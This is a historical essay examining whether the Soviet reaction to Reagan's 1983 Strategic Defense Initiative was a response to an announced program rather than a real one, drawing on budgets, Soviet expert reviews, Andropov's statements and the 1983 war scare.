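# The Soviet Response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative as a Reaction to an Announced Program

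## What Reagan announced and what existed

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, was a United States research program on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and the Department of Defense set up an office to run it in the spring of 1984. The Clinton administration renamed and redirected that office in 1993, and no shield of the kind Reagan described ever went into service.

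The Soviet Union still protested, had its scientists review the idea, approved weapons programs of its own and made SDI a central issue at the summits of 1985 and 1986. Historians still disagree about how much of this SDI caused. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the nuclear-forces researcher Pavel Podvig, attributes part of the disagreement to a long shortage of reliable Soviet documents. More generally, when a government announces a major weapons goal before it has the money, organization or technology to reach it, its rivals have to decide whether to react to the announcement or wait for something more concrete.

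### Missiles, retaliation and the 1972 treaty

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight and coasts the rest of the way. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, divides the flight into four phases. During the boost phase, the rocket climbs on a hot, bright plume with all its warheads still aboard. The agency put this phase at 3 to 5 minutes and thought that missile builders might cut it to about one. In the post-boost phase, a small upper stage releases the warheads and any decoys. These coast through space together during the midcourse phase, then fall back into the atmosphere in the last phase. *Strategic Defense*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favored SDI, gives the defender 30 to 100 seconds for this last phase.

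A defender would most like to hit a missile during its boost phase, when one hit destroys all its warheads before it releases any decoys. But the launch sites lay deep inside the Soviet Union, so the weapon, or at least a mirror to aim a beam, had to be in space within minutes of launch. Planners hoped to add more layers of defense behind this one. Three layers that each stop 80 percent of what reaches them, and fail independently, let through 8 warheads in 1,000. In an attack of 5,000 warheads, 40 would still get through, which is why defending cities is so much harder than defending missile silos.

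Neither country had such a defense in 1983. Each relied on deterrence by retaliation, keeping enough nuclear weapons safe from a first strike (an attack meant to destroy them before use) to devastate the attacker afterwards. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected this arrangement by limiting defenses. The Office of Technology Assessment read the treaty as leaving laboratory research unrestricted, but allowing development and field testing only of fixed, land-based systems and letting each side deploy just one. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, while the United States had closed its own in 1976. Most of the advanced weapons that SDI later studied could not lawfully be developed or tested outside the laboratory.

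Even a shield that leaks can threaten a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 5,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that can stop 500. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 4,500 warheads get through. But if the side with the shield fires first and destroys 4,500 enemy warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the 500 that are left to retaliate.

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if both sides had defenses of middling quality, each might see striking first as its only chance of surviving a war. It called this "a significant and extremely dangerous possibility." The agency thought that a modest defense of missile silos, or a very good defense of nearly everything, would be safer than anything in between. American intelligence reasoned similarly about Soviet defenses. Podvig quotes a 1983 estimate in which analysts doubted that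 Moscow would trust its defenses against a full American attack but expected it to value them against a weakened retaliatory one.

So a Soviet planner did not have to believe in a perfect shield to worry about SDI. Even a mediocre one was reason to worry if the United States also had missiles accurate enough for a first strike, and it was modernizing its missiles at the time. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a first strike would leave the victim with few weapons. Some analysts whose views the Office of Technology Assessment reported thought this far-fetched as long as both sides kept thousands of warheads on submarines and bombers.

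### The speech

Missile defense was a small part of Reagan's speech on 23 March 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) counts 80 percent of its 4,500 words as a case for rearming against the Soviet threat. Reagan introduced the new idea near the end, asking what it would be like if Americans could destroy missiles before they reached the soil of the United States or its allies. He called on scientists to find the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete" (Reagan 1983, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*).

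Reagan ordered something much smaller, an effort "to define" a long-term research and development program. He warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century and would probably take decades. He promised to stay within the ABM Treaty and said the United States was not seeking military superiority. He conceded in advance the Soviet objection that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. In the same passage he said that only modernized strategic forces could give the United States a strong negotiating position, so anyone in Moscow could notice the pairing.

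In the passage on missile defense, Reagan named no sum of money, agency or weapon, and he did not use the words "space" or "laser." He also left open how good the shield had to be and what it had to stop. In one sentence he spoke of ballistic missiles and in another of nuclear weapons in general, which would include bombers and low-flying cruise missiles. The confusion persisted a year later, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger described the goal as a reliable defense against both ballistic and cruise missiles. But the Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984) pointed out that the budget paid only for research on defense against ballistic missiles.

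### From speech to program

Two days after the speech, the White House (1983) announced a directive instructing officials to define a program, as the speech had. The directive ordered a study to guide research funding in the budget for fiscal year 1985, which began in October 1984, eighteen months after the speech.

The program's founding document, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), is dated 6 January 1984 and is more modest than Reagan's speech. In it Reagan ordered a program to show whether defenses were technically feasible, and put off any decision on engineering design until that work was done. He made the Secretary of Defense responsible, asked him to create a management structure and gave priority to weapons that destroy missiles without nuclear explosions. He also wanted an American option ready in case Moscow broke out of the ABM Treaty with a defense of its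 own. He directed that public statements about SDI be "low key." The directive was the most sober account of the program, but it was secret, so Soviet readers were not supposed to see it.

Weinberger then created the SDI Organization. The U.S. Army's history describes it as an agency that drew on several services, with the Army leading much of the work. By May 1984 it had a manager, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who reported directly to Weinberger. In May 1985, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* still cautiously described the research as a way to find out whether and how advanced defenses could help.

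### The money

The Congressional Budget Office counted $991 million of SDI money for 1984. All of it except a $50 million contingency fund came from programs older than Reagan's speech, and just over half of the total was the Army's existing missile-defense work. Budget officials had taken pieces of 27 older budget lines and regrouped them under five new headings. In the 1985 request, only $250 million of the $1,777 million was new money, and the large increase was planned for 1986. The administration also requested $572 million less for the Army's missile defense in 1985 than it had planned before the speech, probably because it had changed its mind about where to base the new MX missile.

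Congress never gave the program as much money as the president requested. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists the request and the appropriation for each year, and the percentages and totals here are calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
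| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Total | 39.7 | 29.5 | 74% |

The total agrees with the "$30-Billion Investment" in the title of a 1993 article by Abrahamson and another former director, Henry Cooper, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The total leaves out some nuclear research at the Department of Energy, for which a later Congressional Budget Office table shows $285 million in 1986 and $360 million in 1987. Spending also lagged well behind appropriations at first. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* reported that the administration had so far spent 2.5 percent of that year's money.

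Abrahamson told Congress in 1984 that, before SDI was created, the Pentagon's internal plans already included about $15 billion for this type of research from 1985 to 1989. As far as budget documents and press reports show, the new plan called for about $24 billion over the same years, but Congress appropriated $14.7 billion. On these figures, SDI received roughly what the Pentagon had planned to spend before the program existed.

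That comparison needs some care because Abrahamson had a reason to make the increase look small, the Congressional Budget Office could not reconstruct the older plans, and Congress might well have cut those plans too. Still, someone in Moscow who followed American appropriations would have seen a much smaller change than someone who followed American speeches or budget requests.

### Could it work?

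The early designs relied on directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser or particle beam. A beam crosses thousands of kilometers almost instantly, which suits it to hitting missiles during a boost phase of a few minutes. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment found no known physical law that ruled out a layered defense. But it judged that many of the technologies had to improve at least tenfold before anyone could build weapons from them, and that protecting nearly all American cities against an unrestrained Soviet attack did not appear feasible. It believed the administration agreed on the last point. The program's working plan was to combine defenses with negotiated cuts in offensive missiles, which probably differed considerably from what most viewers understood from the speech.

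The American Physical Society published the most detailed assessment of beam weapons in April 1987. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis) compared the power that each type of beam had reached with the power it would need.

- Chemical lasers, which draw their energy from burning fuel, had passed 200 kilowatts and needed at least 100 times more. One variety, the iodine laser, stood at 5 kilowatts and needed at least a 100,000-fold improvement.
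- Excimer lasers, which excite a gas with electricity, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules. A ground-based weapon needed at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much.
- Free-electron lasers, which draw light from a fast electron beam, had reached peaks of about 1 megawatt at the wavelength of interest. A weapon needed peaks of 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts.
- Particle-beam accelerators needed a 100-fold increase in voltage and in the fraction of time they could run.

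Laboratories had demonstrated an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but nobody had shown that it could make a useful weapon. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that, even in the best case, a decade or more of intensive research would be needed to judge whether beam weapons could work and survive attack. They did not claim that such weapons were impossible.

Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought the American Physical Society (APS) study of directed energy weapons was too pessimistic and wrote a 70-page paper criticizing it. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel then argued over ten technical points in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. The study panel also did not examine interceptors that destroy a target by colliding with it, a large subject that it had not been asked to cover.

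From the fall of 1986, SDI's managers studied a first phase with hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets to ram Soviet missiles as they rose, and thousands of ground-launched interceptors for the warheads that got past. They moved beam weapons to a later phase. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) judged that, on optimistic assumptions, the first phase might be deployed between 1995 and 2000, and the beam weapons between 2005 and 2015. The first phase might stop anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of a full attack. SDI officials answered that its purpose was to undermine Soviet planners' confidence. They also said that computers could concentrate the ground-based interceptors on defending the most valuable targets under the lightest attack.

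The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about the software that would control the system than about the rockets. No one could test the software under realistic conditions, and the agency saw a significant probability of catastrophic failure, meaning the loss of 90 percent or more of the system's performance, the first time it was used in a real war. SDI's managers disagreed and expected to be able to test the software well enough.

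The program's ambition shrank further as the Cold War ended. In 1990 its managers chose Brilliant Pebbles, a design in which small interceptors orbited separately, each with its own sensors. A year later President George H. W. Bush approved a system to defend against at most a couple of hundred missiles from any source. Congress's auditing office listed the system's three segments as global, national and theater defenses (GAO 1992).

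### What an announcement tells a rival

Political scientists and economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that a speaker can make without penalty even if it is false. A listener who suspects the speaker has a reason to mislead learns little from it. A costly signal is an action, such as building a weapon, whose cost makes bluffing less likely. In a 1997 article on signaling in foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that backing down later would hurt it.

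Reagan's speech cost no money, but it was more than cheap talk. He put his reputation behind the idea by offering his country an escape from nuclear vulnerability on national television. The appropriations were sunk costs that showed Washington was serious about research, but they could not show that a shield would work, because American officials did not know whether it would. Reagan committed no more to his reassurances than to his promises, so a Soviet leader who dismissed the shield as talk had equally good grounds to dismiss Reagan's statement that the United States was not seeking superiority.

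A state can also judge a rival by capability, meaning what its forces can do, or by intent, meaning what its leaders want to do with them. Robert Jervis, in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, explained that the choice is hard because measures one state takes for its own safety often make others less safe, and it is not always clear whether a weapon is meant for defense or attack. In 1983 the two approaches led to different conclusions. The United States had almost no defense against a missile attack, so a Soviet analyst judging by capability could wait, while one judging by intent had to consider that the president had just declared missile defense a national goal.

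Most military planners try to guess what the other side will have in ten or fifteen years, since their own weapons take about that long to develop. Soviet planners looking that far ahead still had a case for waiting. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union would have about as long to develop countermeasures as the United States had to develop the defense.

To tell these possibilities apart, one has to ask what triggered each Soviet response and when, what the government spent or gave up for it, and who pressed for it. A step taken in the summer of 1983 cannot be an answer to an organization that was created the following spring, and a project that engineers had begun in the 1970s cannot have started because of the speech, though the speech may have revived it. A weapons program requires more of a government than a diplomatic note does, and a response can also mean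 giving up an agreement. It matters who pressed for a response because ministries and weapons designers can gain from a foreign threat whether or not they believe in it. If they had wanted a project for years and got it approved after 1983, the approval may be better evidence of their lobbying skill than of fear in the leadership.

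## The Soviet reaction in 1983

Soviet officials answered Reagan within days. TASS, the state news agency, said that his missile defense program would violate the ABM Treaty. Yuri Andropov, who had become General Secretary of the Communist Party four months earlier, then took questions from the party newspaper Pravda. TASS released his answers on 26 March 1983 and Pravda printed them the next day.

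### Andropov's argument

*Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD*, an appendix on ballistic missile defense in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report, contains a translation of the main passage. Andropov conceded that defensive measures might appeal to people unfamiliar with the subject. But he said the United States would keep improving its offensive missiles so that it could strike first, and that if it could also stop the Soviet missiles that survived, the Soviet Union could no longer retaliate. He therefore called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union."

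He then said that when the two governments negotiated the ABM Treaty, they had recognized that offensive and defensive weapons could not be treated separately. They could limit their missiles only if both sides held back on defenses. If the United States now gave up that restraint, he said, a runaway race in both kinds of weapon would follow.

Andropov's objection that missile defenses could support a first strike did not depend on a perfect defense, and Reagan had already conceded the point. Andropov could therefore reply in three days without knowing whether any of the technology would work, so his reply is poor evidence that anyone in Moscow had assessed the technology.

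Andropov did not repeat the TASS charge that Reagan's program would violate the treaty. The American ambassador, Hartman, noticed this at once and pointed it out to Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Hartman did not explain the omission, but the charge would have been hard to defend when Reagan had ordered only research. With no American weapon to point to, Andropov accused the Americans of bad intentions and spoke of what would happen if the idea became reality.

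Hartman thought the tone was the sharpest from a top Soviet leader for some time, but he did not attribute it entirely to missile defense. He suspected continuing irritation over Reagan's speech in Orlando earlier that month, in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." He also saw growing defensiveness about the SS-20, a Soviet medium-range missile aimed at Europe. In the same interview, Andropov accused Reagan of a "deliberate untruth" for saying that Moscow had broken its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

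The Soviet mission to the United Nations circulated the interview there with a *Letter dated 29 March 1983 from the Charge d'affaires a.i.* It also circulated Andropov's interview with the West German magazine Der Spiegel, with a *Letter dated 27 April 1983 from the Permanent Representative*, so the March letter was probably routine publicity rather than a sign of special alarm.

According to *Light Sabres in Space* (Devlin, 1997), Moscow then kept fairly quiet about missile defense for much of the year because it was busy trying to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. TASS took up the subject again in October, after reports that Reagan was considering a multibillion-dollar project to build laser weapons on satellites. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Space arms race warning*, TASS threatened new Soviet weapons if the United States developed defenses in orbit. This time TASS was reacting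 to reports of possible spending, before any money had been spent.

### The August proposals

On 18 August Andropov received a group of Democratic senators in the Kremlin and made two offers about weapons in space. Pell, Long and colleagues (1983), in *Dangerous Stalemate*, printed his statement in full. He promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) into space, and would keep to this for as long as other countries, including the United States, did the same. He also announced a draft treaty, which Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko sent to the United Nations a few days later. Countries that joined would agree to:

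- test and deploy no weapons in space for hitting targets on the ground, in the air or in space;
- refrain from damaging or disturbing other countries' satellites;
- build no new ASATs and scrap the ones they had;
- make no military use of spacecraft with crews.

The ban on weapons in space would have covered the orbiting lasers and interceptors that SDI later studied, so the whole package can look like an answer to Reagan, and some people read it that way at the time. NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* quoted Western arms experts who saw the package as a sign of Soviet concern about the orbital missile defense that Reagan had called for in March.

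Podvig disagrees. He regards the 1983 draft as an extension of the Soviet Union's 1981 proposal for a treaty against weapons in space. He also gives weight to an international campaign by scientists against anti-satellite weapons. The scientists had drafted their appeal before Reagan's speech, so it was not a reply to him, although The Washington Post reported it four days after he spoke.

A comparison of the 1981 and 1983 Soviet drafts supports Podvig. Pell and colleagues found that much of the 1983 text reworked the earlier one, and that the main addition was an offer to dismantle existing anti-satellite weapons and ban new ones. That offer would be odd if Moscow was worried about a missile shield in orbit, because the shield would depend on satellites that those weapons were designed to destroy. This evidence is not conclusive, because the treaty would also have banned the shield's weapons.

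The addition makes more sense as a response to an upcoming American test. The United States was preparing to test a small missile, launched from an F-15 fighter, that would home in on a satellite and ram it. The senators expected it to be substantially more capable than the Soviet ASAT, and suspected that Andropov wanted to turn world opinion against the test. The military experts whom NZPA-Reuter consulted also thought he had timed his offer to coincide with the test. The senators thought the clause on crewed spacecraft was aimed at an older target, the American space shuttle. Andropov mentioned missile defense only in passing, when he remarked that some American legislators saw no need for ASATs or for a missile defense that used space.

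Moscow gave up very little with the 1983 moratorium. It had already tested its own anti-satellite weapon and put it into service, while the United States had not had a working one since 1975. The senators compared the offer to a Soviet proposal to freeze medium-range missiles after Moscow had deployed 351 SS-20s. The draft treaty also required little of Moscow, since it could not take effect until the United States ratified it.

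The moratorium later became a greater sacrifice for Moscow. The United States tested its F-15 missile twice in 1984, though without aiming at a satellite, and Moscow could have used this as a reason to resume its own tests. Yet in July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told American scientists that the moratorium was still in force. Podvig finds that it was still hindering Soviet ASAT work in 1989. In Fearon's terms, Andropov's promise was close to cheap talk when he made it, but it became a costly signal because his successors kept it.

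### What the weapons planners discussed

The best evidence of what Soviet officials were doing privately comes from Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. His notes and copies of official documents, known as the Kataev papers, are now at the Hoover Institution. They include details of the third-quarter 1983 agenda of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the ministries that designed and built Soviet weapons. Podvig counted about 20 meetings and found none whose subject he could link to Reagan's initiative.

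Andropov warned the senators about an arms race in space that same quarter. If the March speech had frightened the leadership into starting new weapons, this commission is one of the first places one would expect to see it. Podvig concludes that the political leaders, the military and the defense industry did not yet appreciate the scale of the American program, and did not take its technologies into account when planning their own forces. They had little information about the program because SDI did not yet formally exist.

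The agenda covers one body for three months, so it does not rule out discussions elsewhere. Formal records from this period also omit a good deal. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, cites the historian Roy Medvedev, who wrote in a biography that the ailing Andropov ran the country partly by summoning advisers and generals to his hospital bed.

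Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission asked a panel under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to review directed-energy weapons. Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov held a series of meetings with the president of the Academy of Sciences, probably in the same year. The speech prompted Soviet officials to seek expert advice, which takes few resources, but no known record shows that it led them to order a new weapon in 1983.

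### Missiles in Europe

Soviet leaders were badly worried in 1983, but mostly about things other than SDI, above all the missiles that NATO was due to start deploying in Western Europe that December. NATO had decided in December 1979 to install 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* recounts that Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel them if the Soviet Union dismantled its own medium-range missiles. The dispute was therefore more than three years old when he proposed SDI.

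The Pershing II's speed frightened Moscow. Andropov told the senators that it would give the Soviet Union six minutes' warning, while Soviet missiles needed at least 20 minutes to reach the United States. In October Ustinov told the defense ministers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that NATO's new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike," one that would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. American officials gave the Pershing's range as 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500 kilometers, which would have been enough.

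The Soviet government did more than protest the Pershing II deployments. Podvig notes that it went to great lengths to ensure Moscow's own missile defense could detect and intercept the missile. When the deployments began, it walked out of the arms talks. It did nothing on that scale about Reagan's shield in 1983. This makes sense because the Pershings had a known number, a delivery date and a range that Soviet specialists could argue about, while the shield had no design.

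Still, the two fears cannot be fully separated. Andropov's case against the shield depended on the United States having missiles fit for a first strike, and the Soviets considered the Pershing II such a missile. Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders saw the shield, the missiles in Europe and the modernization of American long-range forces as parts of one effort to change the balance. The existence of the Pershings probably made them more alarmed by a shield that was still only a plan.

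### The war scare

Some of the alarm was already present about two years before Reagan's speech. On 25 March 1981, Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that their objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The search for such signs became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack." In February 1983, a month before the speech, the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor indicators of an attack.

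Andropov's public language about Reagan's shield reflected a suspicion he already held. In a speech to Warsaw Pact leaders, apparently from January 1983 and published by the National Security Archive, he complained that the United States was imposing a new round of the arms race. He told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans did not want to start a war but were seeking enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without one.

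American forces gave Andropov more immediate grounds for alarm. In the spring of 1983, U.S. Navy aircraft on a mock bombing run probably flew over small islands in the Kuril chain that the Soviet Union claimed. Moscow protested, and according to the National Security Archive, Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people.

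In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger exercise in which about 300,000 people simulated a conventional war in Europe. Eight days after Able Archer ended, Ustinov wrote in Pravda that such exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to the units that would launch them and had stopped all flights except intelligence missions.

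Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster, and skeptics have called it a "war scare that wasn't." The National Security Archive rejects that label, though it also finds no evidence that Moscow was about to launch. It has collected the later recollections of Soviet officers, most of whom described tension without panic. Viktor Yesin, a general in the missile forces, remembered a combat alert but said he and his colleagues knew NATO was running an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name and said he had felt no immediate threat of war. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, agreed that there had been none and suggested that the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand.

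The National Security Archive's account of the scare centers on the missiles in Europe and the exercises, and does not include missile defense. Kataev, whose papers contain the commission's uneventful agenda, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" in which his department kept someone on duty overnight. He went on to talk about the Pershing II, which he thought could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow.

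## How Soviet experts judged the technology

When the Military-Industrial Commission asked for a review of beam weapons in 1983, Soviet scientists could draw on their own country's research instead of relying on American claims. The Soviet Union had spent more than a decade trying to build a laser that could stop a nuclear attack, and had given up on the main project five years earlier.

### Terra-3 and other failures

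Soviet research on powerful lasers for missile defense began in 1964 under Nikolai Basov, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to the laser. *Academician Basov, high-power lasers and the antimissile defence problem* (Zarubin, 2002) describes a program that ran until 1978 and involved many leading institutes of the Academy of Sciences and the defense industry. The website Military Review lists a 500-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser from 1976. The American Physical Society's later figures imply that a chemical laser would need at least 20 megawatts, 40 times as much, to serve as a weapon.

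Terra-3 was the attempt to turn this research into a weapon. The missile analyst Zaloga (1997) writes in *Red Star Wars* that the Vympel design bureau, the main Soviet center for missile-defense research, began it in 1969 to find out whether a laser could destroy incoming warheads. Engineers set up a ruby laser and a carbon dioxide laser at Sary-Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. They learned a good deal about how laser light affects missiles and warheads but did not produce a practical weapon. According to Podvig, the government ended Terra-3 in 1978 because the system had not shown the performance needed to intercept a warhead.

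This failure did not prove that SDI would fail too, because SDI's designers hoped to hit missiles in the boost phase, when the target is a thin-walled rocket full of fuel. Warheads are harder to damage with a laser because they are built to survive the heat of reentry. But Soviet engineers also knew something about hitting missiles in the boost phase. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Energia, the country's leading spacecraft bureau, began studying orbital weapons in 1976, at first with the aim of shooting down American missiles early in their flight.

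In 1976, seven years before Reagan's speech, another design bureau, Kometa, took on a task much like the one he later set. Kometa, which had developed the first Soviet anti-satellite weapon, had to propose a system that could destroy 10,000 warheads and cruise missiles within 5 to 25 minutes. The required success rate was 99.8 percent, which would still let about 20 through. Zaloga writes that Kometa found such a system technically and economically impractical. The government kept funding Fon-1, the larger research program behind the study, which put much of its effort into attacking satellites.

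Lasers remained at Sary-Shagan after 1978, and American officials overrated them. Pentagon officials suggested in the 1980s that the site held a prototype anti-satellite weapon, but Americans who visited in July 1989 found lasers far too weak for that. Zaloga reports that a Terra-3 laser working at low power caused malfunctions on the space shuttle Challenger in October 1984, but members of the crew have denied it.

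### The Velikhov commission

Scientists, military officers and defense industry representatives jointly conducted the official review of 1983. Its chairman, Yevgeny Velikhov, was a plasma physicist who specialized in high-power electromagnetic fields. The panel was not a group of outside critics, since the Military-Industrial Commission had ordered the study and some members represented the organizations that would build a Soviet version of SDI if the government wanted one.

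The panel's main conclusion was that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000. Podvig bases this account on a Soviet memo from December 1986 and a 2002 interview with Nikolai Detinov, who had co-written a book on how Soviet leaders made arms-control decisions. These sources document the predicted date better than the panel's reasoning.

The commission's timetable roughly matched what Reagan expected in his speech and what the US Office of Technology Assessment expected in 1988. Soviet experts who expected prototypes around 2000 were neither unusually frightened nor dismissive.

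A military planner could still find the date worrying because it was only 17 years away. A new weapon takes almost that long to develop, so the Soviet Union would have to start its own research in the 1980s to be ready. The finding also applied only to directed-energy weapons, so it gave no grounds for dismissing the ramming interceptors that later became SDI's first phase.

### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

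Velikhov and several colleagues also organized a study group at the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a public body concerned with the danger of nuclear war. It wrote for publication and worked closely with scientists in the United States. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) identifies its chairmen as Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who ran the main Soviet space science institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a defense analyst. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and a report came out in 1984. In 1986 Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a book, *Weaponry in Space*.

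Soviet scientists argued early on that SDI would be very expensive and difficult, and that the Soviet Union could probably get around it with cheaper measures such as decoys and faster-burning rockets. American critics of SDI made similar arguments. Podvig notes that the Soviet scientists' reports became well known in both countries.

The public reports are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed than the secret review. The leaders wanted Western opinion to turn against SDI, so a report by respected physicists that the shield would not work was useful to them whether or not they agreed with it. Podvig considers it almost certain that the secret commission reached very similar conclusions. That is plausible because Velikhov was a leading figure in both efforts, but Podvig inferred it without comparing the two texts.

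The scientists who doubted that the shield would work also gave a reason to fear the program. In their 1983 draft they warned that a space-based system could also be used to attack, and in 1984 they devoted a chapter to strikes from space against targets on the ground.

The armed forces conducted their own studies, at every level from the defense minister to departments within each service's research institutes. Kataev's notes describe a December 1985 briefing by an SDI study group in the Air Defense Forces. By then the government had approved a large program to match SDI, so some of the expert work came too late to influence that decision.

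### Why skeptical advice did not calm policy

Westwick quotes Sagdeev's later remark that "if Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." In March 1986, three years after Reagan's speech, Gorbachev was already asking his advisers whether they should be less afraid of SDI, and he said they had to overcome their "obsession" with it. He had had access to skeptical reports from his own scientists since taking office a year earlier.

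Detinov told Podvig that the internal studies called for more research on directed-energy weapons, and Podvig thinks this may have helped the defense industry argue for its own projects. The recommendation was consistent with doubts about the technology, because a modest research program is a sensible precaution if a weapon is 17 years away and might matter a great deal. But a ministry that wanted money could quote the recommendation and leave out the doubts.

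The ministries also had their own experts. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft, was pressing for a space program to match SDI. Its central research institute, TsNIIMash, was a main source of the people one Soviet laser scientist called "hotheads," who took the most alarming ideas about SDI seriously. The laser builders were also well connected. Zaloga writes that Nikolai Ustinov, the defense minister's son, headed the bureau that became Astrofizika, one of the two main centers for beam weapons, and lost control of it after his father died in 1984. Astrofizika received about 4 billion rubles between 1969 and 1989, an average of 200 million a year, or 1 percent of the official defense budget for 1988.

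Velikhov and Sagdeev could advise the leadership, but they did not control how the defense industry chose its projects. Podvig finds that these choices were normally made without considering whether a new defense would make war more likely, the main worry of the scientists and of some senior political and military figures. A skeptic therefore had to show that a project would fail technically, and after Terra-3 the industry could always answer that more research would settle the matter.

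Terra-3's failure could mean that laser weapons were beyond anyone's reach for the time being, or that they were beyond the reach of Soviet industry and the Americans might do better. The second explanation was hard to rule out because the United States had surprised Moscow with new weapons before. Westwick writes that the atomic bomb and the cruise missile, among others, gave Soviet officials a lasting faith in American ingenuity. Soviet physicists could explain why their own laser had failed, but they could not be certain what an American laboratory with more money and better computers might do in fifteen years.

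It is less clear how soon the optimists got what they wanted. Zaloga writes that in 1983 Andropov moved the Fon program into a second phase, intended to turn its research into working systems, and increased its funding considerably. If so, the speech quickly led to higher Soviet spending. But Zaloga cites no document for this, and nothing on the Military-Industrial Commission's agenda for that summer supports it, so the order is best treated as unconfirmed.

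### What Gorbachev heard from his advisers

The more alarming advice reached the top. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later went through memoirs and Soviet documents to find out why Gorbachev had taken the program so seriously. Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, quotes material that Gorbachev received from his military and industrial advisers before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. They told him that:

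- the Soviet Union was about four to five years behind the United States in research on space-based missile defense;
- the Americans would begin full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other new weapons in the second half of the 1990s;
- the Americans thought that a defense in several layers should let through at most 0.1 percent of the attacking missiles.

Yonas considers these claims wildly exaggerated, and they were as a description of the American program in 1986, but two of them are less strange than they look. The 0.1 percent figure was the Americans' goal, and three independent layers that each stopped 90 percent would let through exactly that share. The predicted date for full-scale development, the late 1990s, is close to the Velikhov commission's estimate of prototypes around 2000. The skeptics and the alarmists seem to have disagreed less about dates than about how well the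 weapons would work and how far ahead the Americans were.

Some insiders were more worried than these documents suggest. Velikhov wrote in his memoir that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would have weapons in space by 1990. His own commission had thought beam weapons unlikely before 2000.

The claim that the Soviet Union was behind is doubtful. Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy head of the General Staff, said in 1998 that the Soviet Union had been ahead of the Americans in many areas of X-ray laser work, although it had spent far more. Advisers who wanted a bigger budget had a reason to report a gap. Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the space industry and later of the whole defense industry, afterwards called SDI "a bluff and a myth." Yet he pushed for Soviet space weapons, and according to Yonas, he hoped the Americans would waste their money on the shield.

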